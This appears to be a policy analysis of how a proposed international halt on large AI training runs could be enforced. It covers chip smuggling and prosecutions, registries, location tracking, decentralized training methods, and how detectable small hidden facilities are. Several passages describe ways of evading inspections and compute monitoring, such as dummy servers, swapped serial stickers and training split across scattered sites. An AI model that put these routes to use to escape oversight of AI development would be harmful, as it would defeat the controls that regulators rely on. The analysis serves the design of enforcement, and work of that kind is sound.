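Closing the factories that make AI chips would be very expensive. TSMC also makes smartphone chips, and the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and game consoles. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to give up some of their most valuable industries, mainly to enforce a deal between two other countries. Inspecting the factories instead would keep most of the economic benefit and give similar protection for as long as the agreement lasted.

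It is also uncertain whether rebuilding would take so long. Engineers would still know how to make the machines, and a government that feared losing an AI race would spend heavily to go faster. But experienced staff would retire and specialist suppliers would close. Dismantling would have to include the Chinese plants too, since any country that secretly kept a plant would be the only source of new chips.

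Dismantling factories would not remove the chips that already exist. If chips last five years on average, about 5% of today's stock would still work after 15 years. That would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

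## What chip smuggling shows about black markets under a ban

Under a halt, any large cluster that its owner hid from monitors would be contraband. Nobody has tried to enforce such a rule, but the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have built a large trade in them. That trade gives some evidence of how people get forbidden chips, what they pay and how often they are caught.

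### US export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, and a year later it tightened the rules. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip that complied. In April 2025 the department required a license for the H20 too. The department relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 the US government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the think-tank report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (IFP, 2025). The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

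A US official told Congress in July 2026 that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Most of the chips each company may buy must stay outside the mainland, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

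The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has extended the controls to countries that smugglers have used for transit. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

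Congress may soon tighten chip export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

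### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling started small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that hundreds, or plausibly a few thousand, controlled AI chips would reach China that year. It thought independent entrepreneurs were doing most of the smuggling, and expected larger and better-organized efforts to follow.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Those chips would account for about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers abroad. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk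 and send on some of the chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two separate methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The first takes the publicly alleged diversions, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one probably handles, giving a median of 700,000.

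| Year | Estimate | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Analyst Aqib Zakaria produced the 2025 figure for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its count of dealers on the CNAS method.

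The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators detect about 25% of it, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. If the total were 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

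Two of the known cases, one involving servers from Super Micro Computer and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the rest went to China. If the list is representative, a few large buyers whose businesses look legitimate matter far more to smuggling than people who carry chips in their luggage.

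### Three prosecutions

The largest criminal case became public in March 2026, when a federal court in Manhattan unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Prosecutors say the three sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates the total at around 80,000 chips, but notes that the indictment traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025.

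The alleged scheme survived several checks. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but according to court records summarized in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), inspectors were looking at dummy units because the real servers had already gone. A recording from December 2025 allegedly shows a Taiwanese broker and others swapping serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large. The company is not a defendant.

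The Bureau of Industry and Security suspected the front company long before the indictment and put a hold on shipments to it, according to Epoch AI. But the servers traced to China had left in the spring of 2025, and a thousand H100s can complete a run at MIRI's Strict Threshold in 12 days. An investigation that reconstructs a scheme a year later is useful for enforcing export controls, which are meant to slow China down over many years, but it may come too late to enforce a halt.

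Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", and it was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so 74 would hold 592 chips. That is a tiny share of China's total, but it is 37 times the number of chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, even if each B300 counted as only one H100.

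A case from October 2026 may involve a government buyer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, who allegedly used false paperwork and shipped servers through third countries. An FBI official said the man had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government, an allegation no court has yet tested.

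In four of the federal cases, smugglers bought Nvidia chips legally from American suppliers and diverted them further down the supply chain (Faisal 2026, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*).

### The plan for 115,000 Hopper chips

In 2025 Bloomberg found investment documents, tenders and official filings for 39 data centers in western China that were to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. One state-owned site in Xinjiang would have had about 80,500 of these chips. At the time, nobody could legally export either chip to China.

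The documents show that Chinese companies wanted the chips and that local authorities approved projects designed around them, but not that anyone had the chips or knew where to get them. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* notes that there was no direct proof of delivery, although construction was under way. Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought that China had only about 25,000 such chips in total, and people familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could supply more than 100,000.

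Those doubts look weaker now. The Super Micro charges describe one scheme that bought roughly 80,000 chips, and the officials' figure is well below the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2024 alone. So the plan was probably feasible, but that doesn't show that any chips reached Xinjiang. Establishing that would require sales records, an inspection or a witness from the site.

Developers in China openly named banned American chips in permit applications because doing so didn't break Chinese law. Under a halt, they would leave the chips out, and outsiders would lose one of their better sources on who wants chips and how many.

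### Lawful access to restricted chips

Chinese companies also get many advanced chips without smuggling. They have rented chips in data centers abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include these rented chips. Chinese companies have also bought weaker chips made for the Chinese market, such as the H20. Imports of the H20 before the April 2025 restriction amounted to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

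Ownership creates further gaps in enforcement. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia (reported in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms could not freely buy the chips even before Washington issued new guidance in June 2026, and lawyers saw the guidance as mainly a clarification (quoted in Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026).

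The November rule is meant to close the rental gap. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes, 760 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A customer below the threshold could therefore rent enough chips for a training run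 that the draft agreement would forbid.

Renting chips would matter less under a halt than it does now, because it would not matter who rented a chip in a monitored facility as long as inspectors could tell what it was being used for. Smuggling is the better guide to a halt's problems because it hides chips from inspectors.

### What would be different under a global ban

Only one great power backs the export controls. Once a chip is in China, selling it is legal, so its owner is safe and dealers advertise openly. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. If China also enforced a halt, its police could shut these dealers down. That would remove the usual way of buying smuggled chips, since Epoch AI thinks that most smuggled computing power, probably around 82%, passes through such intermediaries. But the surviving dealers would be harder to count, and any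 estimate of the hidden stock would be less reliable than today's.

Controlling production would probably help even more, because smugglers mostly get chips by posing as ordinary customers for new servers. If auditors sent every new chip from the factory straight to a monitored data center, front companies couldn't buy them. Smugglers would be limited to chips sold before the agreement, including those that owners retire. Tom's Hardware suggests that retired Hoppers would be an obvious source for smugglers, but found no evidence in 2025 that anyone had used them.

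A ban on possession would also change how long a violator is at risk. A smuggler's main risk ends with delivery, whereas the owner of a hidden cluster could be caught at any time. If the chance of discovery is p each year, the chance of staying hidden for t years is

(1 − p)^t.

About 35% of clusters would go undiscovered for a decade if the chance of discovery were 10% each year, and about 6% would if it were 25%. These rates are illustrative, but at either one, a group that needs its chips for only a few weeks would probably finish before being discovered.

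Diversion within a country would make enforcement harder. Smuggling chips into China requires an export, with customs forms, freight companies and a foreign buyer, and prosecutors have built their cases largely on the traces these leave. Hiding chips in the country where they already are requires only a truck and another building. Most AI chips are already in the United States, and export controls do not stop shipments between American states. The risk would be greatest in the first weeks of a halt, before inspectors had counted the chips.

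Prices would almost certainly rise under a ban. Smuggled chips already sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One broker supplied servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls.

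The black market also reacts quickly. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, roughly the months when the United States was blocking the H20. Demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when the restriction ended, which suggests that people smuggle less when they have a legal alternative. Under a halt, ordinary businesses could still rent monitored chips for permitted work, so most of today's customers would have little reason to buy illegal ones.

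Higher black-market prices would tempt more people to sell chips but shut out poorer buyers. Suppose a chip that normally costs $31,000 sold for ten times as much. A thousand of them would bring in $310 million, enough to tempt a data center manager or a guard. A state could easily pay that, and so could a rich company willing to break the law, but a university group or start-up could not.

The smuggling record is least reassuring about governments. A government that wants a secret cluster can leave some of its own chips out of its declaration instead of smuggling them in. It also controls the police who would search for them and can threaten anyone who might talk. Smuggling would matter mainly to states that have few chips of their own or want chips that are missing from their official sales records. The state-owned site in Xinjiang shows that local authorities in China were at least willing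 to approve a project that depended on banned hardware.

These differences suggest that a halt could shrink the private black market well below its present size, mainly because new chip production would be controlled and China would enforce the halt. They also suggest that black-market buying by states could grow.

To succeed, a halt would also have to do much better than export controls. Even if smugglers get hundreds of thousands of chips past export controls, China can still be left with much less computing power than the United States. If a halt prevented 99% of the smuggling seen so far, the remaining 1% would be 6,600 H100-equivalents. Used together in one place, those chips could reach the Strict Threshold in under two days. In practice they would be spread among many owners, which offers some protection as long as those owners can't pool them.

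### Registries and resale rules

The simplest remedy is a registry that records who owns each chip and where it is. As a first step, CNAS proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled chip, which it thinks the bureau could do under existing law. The November rule already covers some later transfers. If a data center abroad changes its use of the chips and begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a license even if it had no part in the original export.

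A registry would work well against the most common trick, in which the listed buyer never receives the chips. It would also help track retired chips, because sellers would have to name the next owner. But the record is only as reliable as the physical checks used to verify it. In the Super Micro case, the paperwork matched the serial numbers, but prosecutors say both were false.

A registry that started with the five biggest owners would cover most of the world's AI computing power cheaply. Registering the smaller owners' chips would be more expensive and less complete, and missing chips are most likely to be among them.

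### Location verification

Location checks could show whether a chip is where the registry puts it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2

kilometers away. A reply within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than 100 kilometers from the server. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

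The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available.

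On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software if they are based outside the United States. The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are in an authorized place, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia will also appoint a compliance chief who reports to its chief executive and board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

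The basic method of location verification works at a moderate scale and adds little cost for a data center whose chips are already online. But 100,000 chips are well under 1% of the world's stock, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, as export controls require. Enforcing a halt requires knowing whether a chip is inside a particular building, and a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles.

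A hidden chip would not reply. Investigators could still learn from the missing reply which chip is missing and who had it last, and CNAS sees this as one of the main benefits. They would not learn where the chip went, and they would learn nothing about older chips that never had the software. Foster has also proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, which would be far more useful against a hidden cluster, provided that its owners could not defeat the lock.

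### Rewards, budgets and the Chip Security Act

The evidence for paying informants is stronger than for most of the other remedies, though it comes from another field. CNAS would copy the US program that rewards people for reporting securities fraud, which is also Scher's model for finding covert AI research. Judging by its awards, that program helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties from 2011 to 2024, so it more than pays for itself. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar program for export violations. CNAS would also let private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

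Large smuggling schemes need brokers, warehouse workers and accountants, any of whom might report the scheme for a reward. The broker in the Super Micro case has agreed to give prosecutors information as part of his plea. Rewards would be less effective against a state project whose staff face prison or worse for talking.

More inspectors would cost little compared with the trade they police. CNAS supported raising the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. The $122 million increase is about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

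The Chip Security Act would be the first US law to require such checks for exported AI chips in general. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and lets it choose among several, including location signals, on-site audits and statements from the companies. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", when they should be random or at very short notice. The Super Micro case supports her objection, since the alleged sticker-swapping happened the night before an inspection the group knew was coming.

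Even a stricter version of the bill would leave out most of the computing power a halt has to control. The bill applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad, and nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

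## Training one model across many scattered machines

Hidden chips are much less useful if their owners can't train a model together, and the limit on cluster size in MIRI's draft depends on this. A group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such groups working on one model would need about a week if the distance between them didn't slow training. Distance does slow it, because the machines in a training run constantly exchange data, but researchers have been reducing this slowdown quickly.

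### Why training normally needs fast links

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, the groups average the changes they have computed for the weights, so the copies stay identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this averaging happens several times a second. Each exchange involves about one number per weight in the model. Links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits per second and can keep up, but a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second.

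The total time a run spends on exchanges is roughly

T = (U / H) × (2 × N × b / B).

U is the number of training steps, H is the number of steps between exchanges, N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits sent per weight, and B is the connection speed in bits per second. The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 steps. In the simplest form of training, the machines exchange updates after every step (H = 1) and send 32 bits per weight (b = 32). Each exchange over a home connection would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

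### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Google DeepMind introduced the best-known remedy, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each site starts with the same model and trains it alone on its own share of the data for H "inner" steps. The sites then compare where they started with where they ended up. If θ is the shared set of weights at the start and θₘ is what site m has after its inner steps, the average change across M sites is

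Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

An "outer" update uses Δ to produce a new shared model, and every site continues training from it. The simplest outer update averages the sites' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates and gives a much better model.

The original experiments ran up to 500 inner steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of performance. Sites can also compress what they send. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, while cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

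In Epoch AI's example, taking 500 inner steps between exchanges would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470, and sending 4 bits per value instead of 32 would shorten each exchange from eight days to about one. Total exchange time would fall from 5,000 years to about 16 months. With newer versions of DiLoCo, which send the model in pieces, training would continue during some of that time.

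Nobody has shown that this combination works on a model with 671 billion weights. Every site would also need enough memory for a full copy of the model, plus the extra memory that training requires. The copy alone takes about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes.

### Runs that link several data centers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that policymakers often confuse two kinds of training. In the first, one organization coordinates a run across several of its own data centers. In the second, many people contribute machines over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. The two use similar algorithms but pose different problems for enforcement.

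Large companies already train across data centers. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. They do this mainly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Runs like these would use dedicated fiber and enormous buildings, so spreading them across sites would do little to hide them.

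Google's recent work is more relevant to a halt because its training method needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports a simulation of training across eight data centers in which the conventional method needed 198 gigabits per second and the new one needed 0.84. Both figures are for a model with 5 billion weights, trained on chips that spend 95% of their time computing.

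The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one place and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same connections. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the second comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a conventional run over such distances would have reserved more bandwidth.

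In these experiments, the new method caused little loss of quality. At 9 billion weights, it scored 68.0 on a set of text tests, against 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. The experiment that used the most computation trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is three times MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 but 3% of the Strict Threshold.

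The new method also tolerates mixed and unreliable hardware. A run that combined two generations of Google's AI chips, some noticeably slower than others, produced a model as good as one from a run in which every site waited for the slowest site. Old chips of different types could therefore help train the same model, which makes retired hardware more useful.

### Runs on contributed machines

Several start-ups train models on machines that outsiders contribute over the internet. The table compares three of their models with two trained conventionally. The FLOP figures use the standard rule of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four answer choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

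| Model | Training hardware | Weights | Training FLOP | Compared with 10^22 | Compared with 10^24 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Internet; up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 6 times | 6% | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research), early version | Internet; approved contributors | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29 times | 29% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Internet; up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48 times | 48% | 67.1% |
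| LLM360 K2 | Conventional cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 55 times | 55% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | Conventional cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 84 times | 84% | 65.6% |

The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The paper, published in March 2026, describes the training run as the largest collaborative run of its kind at the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join through Covenant AI's network, Templar, and at least 70 participants did at some point.

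The participants exchanged updates after every 30 inner steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest, each as a 2-bit value plus its position. They saved what they had left out and added it to later updates, which is probably why 2 bits were enough here but not in Google's tests. Altogether, this cut the traffic more than 146-fold. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model from 2024, was about 82%.

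Covenant-72B is good evidence that training over the internet can match conventional training at about half the Strict Threshold. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models were trained on different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B did much better than K2 at following instructions but worse on school-level math problems (63.9% against 79.0%). The other two internet-trained models look worse, though Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a conventional model from the same period trained with similar computation.

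The run was slower than MIRI's assumptions would imply. At the reported pace and average participation, it would have taken about 80 days without interruptions, and reaching 10^24 FLOP would have taken about 170. At the speed MIRI assumes for violators, the same chips would have finished the run in about 18 days. Most of the difference came from the chips running well below that speed, and only a small part came from communication.

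These contributors used groups of eight B200s, not home computers. A B200 does a little over twice as much work as an H100, so each group comes to about 18 H100-equivalents. Under MIRI's draft, every group would have been over the limit and would have had to move into a monitored facility, while INTELLECT-1's groups of eight H100s would have stayed within the limit.

Post-training is easier to spread out than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to make INTELLECT-2 by post-training an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems worse than the original model, though decentralized training may not be the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a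 centralized cluster.

### How far it could scale

According to Epoch AI, the largest internet-based runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier training. In December 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest conventional runs. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the start-ups behind them could get enough chips this decade.

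Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large as those of 2025. It bases this on two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a hundred days of training would use 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

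Both projections are well above MIRI's Strict Threshold, which a decentralized run could reach just by doubling in size. But they describe legal, public networks. Folding@home attracted volunteers because it was openly doing medical research, and Bitcoin pays its participants. Under a halt, nobody could openly advertise for contributors to a forbidden model or pay them through a public market. The projections are therefore better evidence that the technology can scale than that a hidden group would find the chips.

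Memory is the main remaining technical limit for small machines, because basic DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site. Developers can instead split a model's layers among machines, as Pluralis Research did to train a model with 7.5 billion weights on a volunteer network. The machines must then constantly exchange intermediate results, although Pluralis has found ways to shrink these up to a hundredfold. This exchange is less of a problem for larger models, because the amount of calculation grows faster with model size than the amount of data to send.

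Adding sites also wastes computation, because copies that train separately drift apart. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. From this, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster. That is a long extrapolation, and Google's experiments with eight sites found almost no loss for larger models. Still, the waste is a bigger problem for a group with few chips than for a company with many.

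Unreliable participants have been a smaller problem. In a Google simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the new method did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when it could adapt to failures. Covenant AI handled dishonest participants by testing whether updates improved the model and rejecting any that looked copied.

Gaming PCs could therefore add to a hidden stock of chips, but there is little evidence that they could add much. They have slow connections and little memory, and it takes a great many of them to match a few AI chips. The largest distributed training runs with published hardware details, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, relied on data-center chips.

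### What this means for the limit on cluster size

Spreading a run over many sites wouldn't make it legal under MIRI's draft, because the limits on total computation would still apply. Google's connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second would fall below the draft's 25-gigabit test for linked machines, but the draft would still count the sites as one cluster because they would be working on the same job.

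Inspectors still have to find out that the machines are working together. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI concludes that limiting a cluster's computing power alone is not enough, and recommends limiting its memory too, backed by chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. This conclusion is more credible because it identifies a weakness in MIRI's own proposal.

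The draft's ban on research into decentralized training would come too late for some methods, which are already public. Since Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, Google has described its new method in detail and Covenant AI has released its model's weights. More research becomes public each year without an agreement. A ban could still slow further progress, because developers have not yet tested many of these techniques together or at large scale. Verifying it would be as difficult as verifying a ban on other algorithm research.

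Monitoring smaller clusters is a more direct response. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centers. A year later, the draft set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Such a low limit makes scattered training harder because developers need more sites to assemble the same computing power, but it also brings many more owners under the rules.

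Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching mainly for secret data centers. This is the most robust of MIRI's answers because low-communication methods let chips be spread out but, as Kryś and colleagues point out, don't reduce the number needed. The losses from separation can even increase it. If only a few thousand chips escape monitoring, spreading them out can't give them the computing power of a million.

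Limits on data traffic at declared data centers would have to be stricter too. In Google's simulation, a limit of 10 gigabits per second would have stopped conventional training across eight sites but not the new method. The limit would have to be low enough to stop training with current algorithms, and inspectors would have to lower it as compression improves.

Some critics think the whole approach will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a researcher named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computing in general. The review itself warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Mueller's argument is weaker for now because large training runs depend on specialized chips from a few suppliers, and a halt can try to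 control those chips without controlling every computer.

### Whether coordination gives a project away

A common reply is that a project with many participants is hard to keep secret, and this applies well to volunteer networks. Covenant AI coordinated its run on a public blockchain, and participants uploaded their updates to storage run by one company, Cloudflare, at addresses everyone on the network could see. Police could have joined the network, identified other participants or asked Cloudflare to close the accounts.

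Future networks might be harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe designs in which machines coordinate directly with one another and carry on when some drop out, leaving no central operator to shut down. As of 2025, no training network had fully achieved this. Even if one did, investigators could still join it if it accepted strangers.

The reply is weaker against a government or company that owns all the sites. Such an owner doesn't have to recruit strangers, and its machines may communicate only occasionally. INTELLECT-1's machines communicated about every 38 minutes. Monitoring internet traffic might reveal that several sites were working together, but Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

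More sites do give investigators more chances. If each of n sites has a probability p of being discovered in a year, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that all of them stay hidden is

(1 − p)^n.

If each site has a 5% chance of being found within a year, and discoveries are independent, 20 sites have only a 36% chance of all lasting the year. Discoveries probably wouldn't be independent, though. Sites that train one model are likely to share staff, suppliers or sources of money, so finding one could lead investigators to the rest, which is why forensic accounting and whistleblowers matter. A small site is harder to find than a large one, but splitting a project into 20 sites makes discovery less likely only if it cuts the risk at each site by more than a factor of about 20.

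## How small a hidden facility can be and still be found

Splitting a covert project into small sites helps only if small sites are much harder to find. The chance that investigators find a particular facility within a year, p, rises with the facility's size and the investigators' effort, and falls with the care the owner takes to hide it. Nobody has measured p for hidden AI facilities, so any estimate has to start from what a facility needs and who might notice.

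Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training runs get smaller. Inspectors who watch declared data centers or track new chips already know where to look, so a lower limit mainly raises their costs. Investigators searching for hidden chips have to pick out one building among many, which is harder when the facility is smaller and looks more like its neighbors.

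### What a facility needs at three sizes

| | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the computers | 150 megawatts | 1.5 megawatts | 24 kilowatts |
| Power with cooling | 180–210 megawatts | About 2 megawatts | About 30 kilowatts |
| Floor space | About 20,000 square meters | About 200 square meters | One or two server racks |
| Cost | $5.7 billion | $57 million | $0.6 million (hardware only) |
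| Interruptions during training | One every half hour | One every two days | One every four months |
| People who would know | Hundreds or thousands | Perhaps dozens | One or two |

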